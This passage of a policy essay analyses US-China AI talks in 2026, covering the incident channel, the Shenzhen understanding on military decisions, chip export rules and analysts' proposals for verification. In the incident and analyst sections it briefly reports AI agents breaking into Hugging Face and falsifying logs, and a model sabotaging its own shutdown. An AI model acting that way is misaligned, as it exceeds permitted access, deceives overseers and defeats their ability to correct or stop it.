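| **Dialogue** | The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | The two countries agreed to launch a dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| **Next meeting** | By November 2026 | In November |
| **Incidents** | They agreed to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents" | They will establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents |
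| **Name** | Both agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | China respects the American wording and goes on saying "artificial intelligence" |

The two accounts differ only on the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and he wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese ministry neither accepted the term nor contradicted him, replying that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording".

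Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people in almost every field, whereas the US government uses "super intelligence" for much of what others call AI. The White House's version applies the term only to "applicable technologies", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, but it is not clear which technologies those are. Two officials could therefore agree to report every serious "SI incident" but mean different events.

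The leaders also differed over what the talks were for. Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's remark at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi also called for "healthy" competition, comparing it to a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other.

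China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said a fair relationship included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which gives the Chinese side's view of the visit. China can read American controls on advanced chips as a breach of that principle, because they are meant to preserve a lead. Nothing in the American account of the summit suggests that Washington accepted Wang's definition.

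The two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. That work is separate from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident could easily involve both.

### Which incidents would count?

Berkowitz pointed out right after the summit that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. These questions were still open seven weeks later. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

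Analysts differ on which AI incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They then tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, VOA reports, citing Reuters. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about this incident under Triolo's standard, but probably not under Chan's.

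Governments also have to know about an incident before they can report it. Triolo said each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to judge the reports. The missile-launch notices that the United States and Russia exchange are much simpler, since each government plans its own launches. An AI company may take days to discover what its system has done, and then has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet.

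Another Brookings scholar, Melanie Sisson, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would be most valuable if it helped a government tell the two apart while an attack was under way. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the same channel to call it an accident, so a warning would need to include some evidence, such as logs or a description of how the system escaped its controls. This evidence could reveal how the system works or where its defences are weak, which is a version of the transparency-security trade-off. Triolo therefore thinks that the channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

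The trade-off may also be worse for the United States. The incidents VOA describes, at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal, involved OpenAI's systems. If the most capable systems, and so perhaps the most serious accidents, continue to be American, honest reporting would give China more information than it gave the United States. Washington would then have a reason to keep the threshold high. China would report less, but outsiders could not tell whether its companies had fewer accidents or it disclosed fewer of them.

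### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Bessent explained the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, saying the two countries would keep competing over AI but should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, and said that as the technology advanced, the two countries would have to show how two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

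Bessent's argument is close to the foundation view, because he presented the dialogue as something rivals need while they remain rivals. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying that the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel for warnings, so it was not yet in place.

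Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Mint, citing Bloomberg, quotes him as adding that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

If both governments accept it, this goes further than the Lima statement in one respect, since it covers military decisions in general and not only nuclear ones. In other ways it is weaker:

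- The leaders in Lima affirmed human *control*, whereas Bessent spoke of people being *involved*. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved.
- He did not define a "major" military action. A missile strike on a ship might be one, while a swarm of drones jamming the same ship's radar might not.
- Both governments published the Lima sentence. The Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, VOA reports.

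China has not confirmed it in the same terms either. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Bessent's account next to one from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua was describing a proposal by Xi, and the words it reported were about AI in general and did not mention the armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes an agreement on military decisions.

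Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. Without definitions that set clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Any military that values speed faces the same danger. Each side wants its rival to slow down but would prefer not to go first, so a vague promise does little to reassure either.

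It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI and both wanted regulations. But neither VOA nor Mint mentions a separate session, an exchange of testing methods or a date for opening the incident channel. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round. Either way, the only known result is the understanding that Bessent described.

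Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, VOA reports, but also said "we have to watch it". He may accept national rules and object only to international ones. If so, an agreement with China could coordinate what each country does at home but would be unlikely to create a joint authority over them.

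### The chip rule that took effect the same day

A new American export control on advanced chips took effect on 19 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips' computing power from data centres in other countries. The US government had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

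The new rule closes much of that gap. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Each chip therefore counts for about 16,000 units, so a data centre that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company provides 8 million units and stays below the threshold. Two such centres that are linked and share the work provide 16 million units together, so exporters need a licence to supply them.

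According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company, because US officials see a risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The rule also formally cancelled most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the government had never enforced.

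The Commerce Department's export control office announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. Crediting other parts of the government in this way is unusual, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of a split inside the administration over whether to issue the rule at all. The announcement also means that Bessent's Treasury Department wrote the new restriction while he was leading the AI talks with China.

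China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he told Trump they should manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation, and that China's official summary did not mention the chips. This is a mildly encouraging sign that the dialogue could outlast such disputes, since in 2022 China cancelled military talks in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders in November and had strong reasons to avoid a public quarrel, so his restraint reveals little about how he would treat the AI dialogue at another time.

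The United States also still allows companies to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, although Bessent said there had been few orders because China was developing its own chips. Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The United States seems to want to keep China some distance behind rather than cut it off completely.

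### Agreements without limits

Each of these steps is a limit on weapons or related activities, a confidence-building measure, a declaration of principle or a forum for talks:

| Step | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | May 2024 | Forum, held once |
| Lima statement on nuclear use | November 2024 | Declaration |
| Decision in Beijing to open a dialogue | May 2026 | Plan for a forum |
| First exchange, within the trade consultations | September 2026 | Forum |
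| Super Intelligence Dialogue | September 2026 | Forum |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | Confidence-building measure, not known to be in operation |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | November 2026 | Declaration, described as agreed by one side only |

None of them is clearly a limit. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding come closest, since both concern how states use weapons. The Shenzhen understanding could become a limit if it had a written text, a definition of "major" and some way to check compliance. The chip rule limits something, but it is not arms control because the United States imposed it on China without its consent.

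This record offers almost no support for the view that arms control ends competition. The two countries have not settled any of the disputes behind their rivalry, and both are still developing AI as fast as they can. Neither government has announced a date by which limits should follow from the dialogue, though supporters of this view could still call the dialogue a first step.

The talks between the two governments fit the view of arms control as a basis for cooperation better than the view of it as an end to competition, at least in intent. The governments agreed to talk while still rivals, in the same summer as a series of alarming incidents, and Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was more cautious. He thought that dialogue could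 build confidence, but that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The results so far resemble the vague 1973 agreement to consult about nuclear war more than the detailed naval rules of 1972.

Some of the record also supports the advantage view. Neither government has accepted any restriction on what it does well, and the United States tightened its hold on computing power while it negotiated. Talking may suit China too, since long negotiations would give it time to develop its own chips. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, argues that Xi's goal in his three summits with Trump was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. But the agreements on AI do not yet have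 terms that could steer the competition, as Laird hoped SALT I would, and the United States has pursued its advantage through export controls that it can change without asking China.

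## What do analysts want a US-China AI agreement to do?

The United States and China have not said what their AI dialogue should lead to. Analysts have suggested many answers, often starting from the failed Geneva meeting of May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. They conclude that both delegations should include experts next time. Others conclude that China only wanted American chips, or that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing.

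### Exchange methods and leave limits for later

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, warn against treating the US-China dialogue on AI as an arms control negotiation. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test AI models for a few dangers, including help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up. The talks would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models, and the United States would not press China to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Red lines might come later, once the meetings had restored a minimum of trust.

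MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their precedent. They argue that each government wanted human control for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. This is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's account, in which the two sides negotiated over the statement for more than a year. If so small a step took that much bargaining, it may be difficult to keep bargaining out of the new dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander were also slightly too pessimistic in July 2026, when they thought Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. By late September the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, though without red lines.

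Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each government to make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better and show each what the other was doing, without requiring trust. If a Chinese official said that China tests for a certain danger, American officials could not simply believe him, but a detailed conversation would show whether he understood the danger. China also has experience to share, since its regulators have spent four years building a system for registering and testing AI models.

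Sheehan admits that learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the United States should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. American officials reasoned similarly when they told Moscow about coded locks for nuclear weapons.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), his colleague Scott Singer suggests that the two sides compare how they organise teams to attack their own models and find weaknesses, but not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for these risks, and a co-founder of the American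 company Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, makes proposals for three kinds of risk:

- **Misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups.** The two governments could agree which infrastructure deserves protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.
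- **Malfunctions.** A technical group could meet regularly, and agencies could name emergency contacts, who might later become part of a fuller crisis mechanism.
- **Effects on society.** Talks on protecting children and on jobs would be the least sensitive, so they would be an easy way to show goodwill.

Xiao goes further than MacCarthy and Schonander, because a list of cyber activities that both governments avoid would be close to arms control, even if it were voluntary. In another essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, she cites the hotlines, arms control agreements and confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Those precedents support her more definite proposals, since the naval rules of 1972 worked better than the general promise to consult made in 1973.

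All these plans need officials who can act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China has no agency with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models, while several American agencies are competing for the role. Xiao sees a similar gap in both countries between governments, which have the authority, and the companies and universities that have most of the knowledge.

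### Precautions that neither side would take alone

Sheehan's approach works if each country benefits enough from its own precautions to justify their cost. Suppose a safety measure prevents harm worth 3 at home and 2 in the other country. If it costs 2, each government will adopt it without an agreement. If it costs 4, a government that acts alone loses 1, so neither will adopt it. But if both did, each would gain 3 from its own measure and 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. This is the Prisoners' Dilemma again, and sharing test methods solves it only if the exchange makes the measure cheaper.

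Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hawkish views on China, thinks that careful vetting of new models is this kind of precaution. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes his argument. In the summer of 2026 the US government kept two powerful models off the market while it assessed them. Doing so routinely would slow American companies and could let China catch up. Harris therefore sees only two ways for the US to be this cautious without risking its lead. It could agree an enforceable and verifiable treaty with China, or it could disrupt China's AI industry by means short of open war. He thinks verification would be very hard but still takes the treaty seriously.

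Sheehan concedes that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* recommended that the governments use their September dialogue to discuss the speed of AI development.

### McGuire: pressure first, agreement later

Chris McGuire also wants an agreement eventually, but he doesn't think China would keep a serious one now. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (May 2026), he expects AI safety agreements to put "some constraints" on Chinese development and suggests that China might value even "modest constraints" on American AI. He would confine the current dialogue to safety and leave the agreement for later, although MacCarthy and Schonander quote these phrases as if he wanted to negotiate such limits now. All three agree that export controls should stay out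 of the talks.

Analysts differ over what should happen outside the talks. McGuire wants "maximum pressure", which means closing every gap in the export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models 4 times as capable as Chinese ones, and a two-year lead makes them 64 times as capable. With the longer lead, he expects Beijing to see American systems as a grave threat and find even modest limits on them worth having. He also expects it to comply, for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

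McGuire's historical precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis. He says that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators had achieved nothing substantive before it, but that nine months later the two countries had a hotline and a partial test ban. This slightly overstates the change, since both had signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Still, the crisis clearly made agreement easier. Chinese leaders have never had such a fright, and McGuire would rather create pressure than wait for an AI disaster to frighten them.

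The Cold War gives his plan mixed support. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 agreements while it was well behind in long-range missiles, and Fearon's model also predicts that a state that would suffer badly without a deal will accept worse terms. But neither agreement required the Soviet Union to stay behind. Moscow rejected the freeze proposed in 1964, which would have, and limited its missiles only after building enough to approach parity. China has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons, usually insisting that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. A larger American lead in AI might therefore prompt China to build more before signing anything.

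McGuire could reply that the United States can deny China advanced chips but could not stop the Soviet Union from making missiles. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. But The Wire China introduces an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, by saying he argues that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries should seek a safety agreement now, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could lead to conflict and undo progress towards a global safety framework.

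McGuire's argument about compliance is also incomplete. He says any agreement signed now would be impossible to verify. A better AI model could help analysts interpret evidence of cheating, but it would not get inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

By November 2026 American policy looked much like McGuire's plan, with talks and tighter chip controls at the same time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding and, in the same interview, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The understanding seems to count against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) had been more hopeful that they could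 agree on measures to prevent military accidents. But Bessent's wording is too vague, and China's confirmation too weak, to settle whether McGuire was right.

### Wright: narrow deals between enemies will not be enough

Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero newsletter, supports a treaty for broader reasons than Harris does. He argues that dangerous AI crosses borders so easily that no country can protect itself through national policy alone. He thinks "surgical" deals like those of Cold War arms control will not be enough, though Americans who want to limit the damage while staying hostile to China often point to them. As AI improves, he argues, the two governments will need to coordinate their policies in ever finer detail, which will require close economic, cultural and scientific ties. Those ties would also produce what he calls "organic transparency", informal knowledge of what the other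 side is doing that adds to whatever a treaty reveals.

Argentina and Brazil are probably the best precedent for this view. Their joint nuclear inspections developed alongside closer trade and frequent visits between their presidents. But they began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980, under military governments and before most of these ties had formed, so a narrow agreement can also come first.

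The history of AI research gives Wright less support. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recalls that for much of the past decade Chinese and American researchers attended the same conferences and companies worked in a fairly open market. Those contacts helped produce shared principles, including meaningful human control, but they did not stop AI from becoming central to the rivalry. Openness also lets rivals copy each other. American officials and companies now accuse Chinese firms of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Wright would have to show that the knowledge gained through wider ties outweighs the harm from copying for governments that value every month of their lead.

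Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the two countries can make verifiable agreements without such closeness. The United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power plants abroad, sought military advantage and signed arms control agreements in the same decades. They argue that China will eventually build powerful AI whatever Washington does, so the United States should compete hard and still agree on guardrails, probably verified by tracking the use of computing power. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. This is much less than the engagement Wright wants but, unlike the Brookings plan, it touches on the political quarrel.

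### Those who want no limits at all

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the idea of talks a week before the May summit. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits, arguing that a country that keeps them will fall behind one that doesn't. The paper cites Japan's departure from the naval treaties, although the United States had for years built less than those treaties allowed. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building a huge biological weapons programme. The paper argues that an AI treaty would be just as easy to evade, because forbidden research looks like permitted research and AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

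The convention is the better precedent because it had no inspections, so it shows what can happen to an unverified ban. R Street's argument would weaken if the United States and China found something in AI that they could count. Brundage and Werner suggest counting computing power.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also distrust talks on regulation. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. The two argue that China wants limits on AI because American courts would make American companies obey them, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and expertise, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as quickly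 as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg's technical argument is that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email campaign. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that its ideas and structure came out of a conversation between one of them and Claude. The argument is sound for a model's use but weaker for chips, which are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install.

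They also give three historical warnings. Germany broke the arms limits that the victors of the First World War imposed on it in the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but did nothing, which shows a lack of will to enforce the limits. Soviet treaty violations are a closer parallel, since Moscow had freely signed the treaties it broke. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which he proposed in 1953, spread nuclear technology for peaceful use, and some of it helped countries to build weapons. Because the programme did not limit anything, it is a better warning to people who want to exchange technical methods, and Sheehan's rule of thumb is an attempt to avoid the same mistake.

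The embargo that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also depends on tracking chips. They describe how smugglers lied about where servers were going and how Chinese entities tried to rent computing power they could not buy. A government that cannot find advanced chips will struggle to enforce either an embargo or a treaty, so better tracking would make both more practical.

### Chinese doubts

Several Chinese scholars who support the dialogue also explain why others in China distrust it. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao writes that many in China see the American-led approach to AI as an exclusive system and suspect that talk of security hides an effort to contain China. She adds that Western officials often expect rules and transparency to create trust, whereas Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for cooperation. Before 1960, many Westerners similarly assumed that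 arms control depended on trust. Xiao does not expect such trust soon and would settle for narrow technical cooperation that makes miscalculation less likely.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Economist article *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior state. According to McGuire, leading strategists in the Chinese armed forces have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

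There is a military reason for this caution, which Qi Haotian explains in his chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). If AI makes hidden missiles much easier to find, the stronger state may be able to destroy the weaker one's nuclear forces, and the weaker state may feel it has to use them or lose them. For a government with that fear, freezing the present gap in AI would also preserve the danger. Qi also thinks the competition is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries are seeking an advantage as well as safety, and he warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

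Cold War history gives Chinese sceptics some support. Laird privately expected the cap on missile launchers to favour American technology, which is the kind of plan they suspect. But a limit can also help the weaker side, as Gray thought the ABM Treaty helped Moscow, and Dodge and Hochberg fear that an AI agreement would help China in the same way. Sceptics in each country expect limits to favour the other, and they cannot both be right about the same terms. A freeze at present levels would favour the United States, while a ceiling that only the leader had nearly reached would favour China.

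American officials have added to the suspicion. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead". *MAD problem* finds that some people in China think American laboratories use safety concerns to control the technology, while others fear that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets. McGuire's plan would do little to reassure them, since it combines safety talks with an effort to widen the American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander are more careful on this point, saying that nobody should use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

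Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has set out conditions that might make cooperation acceptable. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises her view that the two countries could exchange incident reports and testing methods as equals. China would not join frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and neither side should use security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries to have a say. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model, but this condition would make it a difficult one, because the treaty accepted five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons.

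Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, suggests building on the Lima statement by having Britain, France and Russia adopt it. Experts would then work through the steps of a nuclear decision to agree where AI is acceptable. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects verification problems and a lack of trust to make even limited military agreements difficult.

Xiao blames both governments for the poor conditions. Washington adds sanctions while asking to discuss shared risks, and Beijing has not published an agenda for the serious technical talks it asks for. In September she urged both not to impose new restrictions just before a round of dialogue. Two months later, the American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

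These scholars probably favour talks more than many Chinese officials do. Several write for foreign readers, and Xiao's centre has held fourteen rounds of unofficial AI talks with Brookings since 2019. AI Safety in China notes that such experts do not speak for the government, though they help shape the domestic debate.

### Where the quarrel is about facts and where it is about purpose

McGuire and Mallaby both want a safety agreement but disagree about the effect of the chip controls. Mallaby thinks the controls have failed, while McGuire thinks they have slowed China and would slow it much more if their gaps were closed. Better evidence about the controls could bring the two closer.

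In other cases, analysts recommend similar policies for different purposes. McGuire wants tighter controls to bring about an agreement, whereas Dodge and Hochberg want tighter controls instead of an agreement. R Street and MacCarthy both want talks without binding limits. R Street wants to leave American companies free to stay ahead. In Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, MacCarthy hopes the talks could start a retreat from an all-out contest for supremacy.

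| Position | What it is meant to achieve | The factual claim it most depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander; Sheehan | Safer AI in both countries while they compete | Each government will take enough precautions for its own reasons |
| Xiao | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings, without containment | Both face dangers serious enough to outweigh distrust |
| McGuire | An agreement that China keeps, with the United States well ahead | Export controls can widen the gap, and a wider gap will bring China to terms |
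| Mallaby | A safety agreement soon | Export controls have failed |
| Wright | Close coordination between the two governments | Dangers cross borders too easily for narrow deals to contain them |
| R Street Institute | Contact in a crisis, with American companies unrestrained | Neither side could verify limits on AI |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Lasting American superiority | China would cheat, and the United States can deny it what it needs |

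Proof that China was complying would answer some objections to an agreement but not others. If inspectors could provide it, McGuire would lose his main objection to an early agreement. Dodge and Hochberg would lose one of their two objections, but would still object that a limit both sides obeyed would slow the leader and help the follower. Proof would only partly satisfy R Street, which also worries that limits would let other countries catch up. Proof of US compliance would likewise not satisfy anyone on the Chinese side who objects to a freeze that leaves China in second place.

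The more danger an agreement would remove, the greater the risk of cheating the United States can accept. Suppose the United States gains 10 from a limit if China keeps it and loses 15 if China cheats in secret. It should then sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below 40 per cent. If the limit would prevent a much greater danger, so that the gain is 30, signing makes sense up to about 67 per cent. Two officials who want the same thing and both put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent could therefore disagree about signing because they differ on how much danger the limit would remove.

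The facts in dispute are hard to establish. McGuire put the American lead at eight months in May. Contributors to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* disagreed in June. One said the gap was widening, and another said it makes little sense to speak of a single national lead when AI has so many uses. Since then, according to Xiao, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American systems. American writers cite China's record as a reason to expect cheating, but a Chinese strategist could reply that the United States has often withdrawn from arms control treaties.

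Analysts who accept that the danger is real disagree about what to do. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that the United States should keep such technology from its adversaries and move faster. Xiao cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain them, which she takes as evidence that the United States and China need each other when AI fails.

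## Could limits on AI hold while the two countries keep competing?

Opponents of an AI treaty say inspectors would have nothing to count. Brundage and Werner reply that inspectors could count computing power. Both sides may be right, because some parts of AI are much easier to monitor than others.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, prevents some agreements and not others. They think two features explain most of the difference.

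Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. How easily they can depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, whereas many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

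The other feature is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine something with many uses may learn about weapons and products that the agreement doesn't cover, which makes the transparency-security trade-off worse. Together the two features give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go |
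| **Hard to tell apart** | Plants that make nuclear material. States need close inspections but can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since about 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe checked this pattern against 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five fell into the worst category, which they call the "dead zone". Only one of the five, biotechnology, has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no inspections. The sample is small and the researchers scored the technologies themselves, but the records of failed negotiations support their findings.

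The best of those records concern weapons for attacking satellites. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s, spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American activities in space. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same governments agreed on detailed missile inspections in 1987.

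Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike, any sign of their purpose will lie inside the code, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggested rules on what states do with AI instead of limits on which AI systems they have, because outsiders can judge actions by their effects. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is closer to a rule of this kind. But under such rules, a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for some cyberattacks, but not for superintelligent systems if, as some people think, their first serious failure could be irreversible.

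### Chips, data centres and models

The forecast about the dead zone is mainly about military uses of AI. A limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train a model would apply to civilians and soldiers alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They would need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as using an existing model to answer customers' questions. The three things that an agreement might limit differ a good deal in this respect:

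| | Can outsiders spot a violation? | What might inspectors learn? |
|---|---|---|
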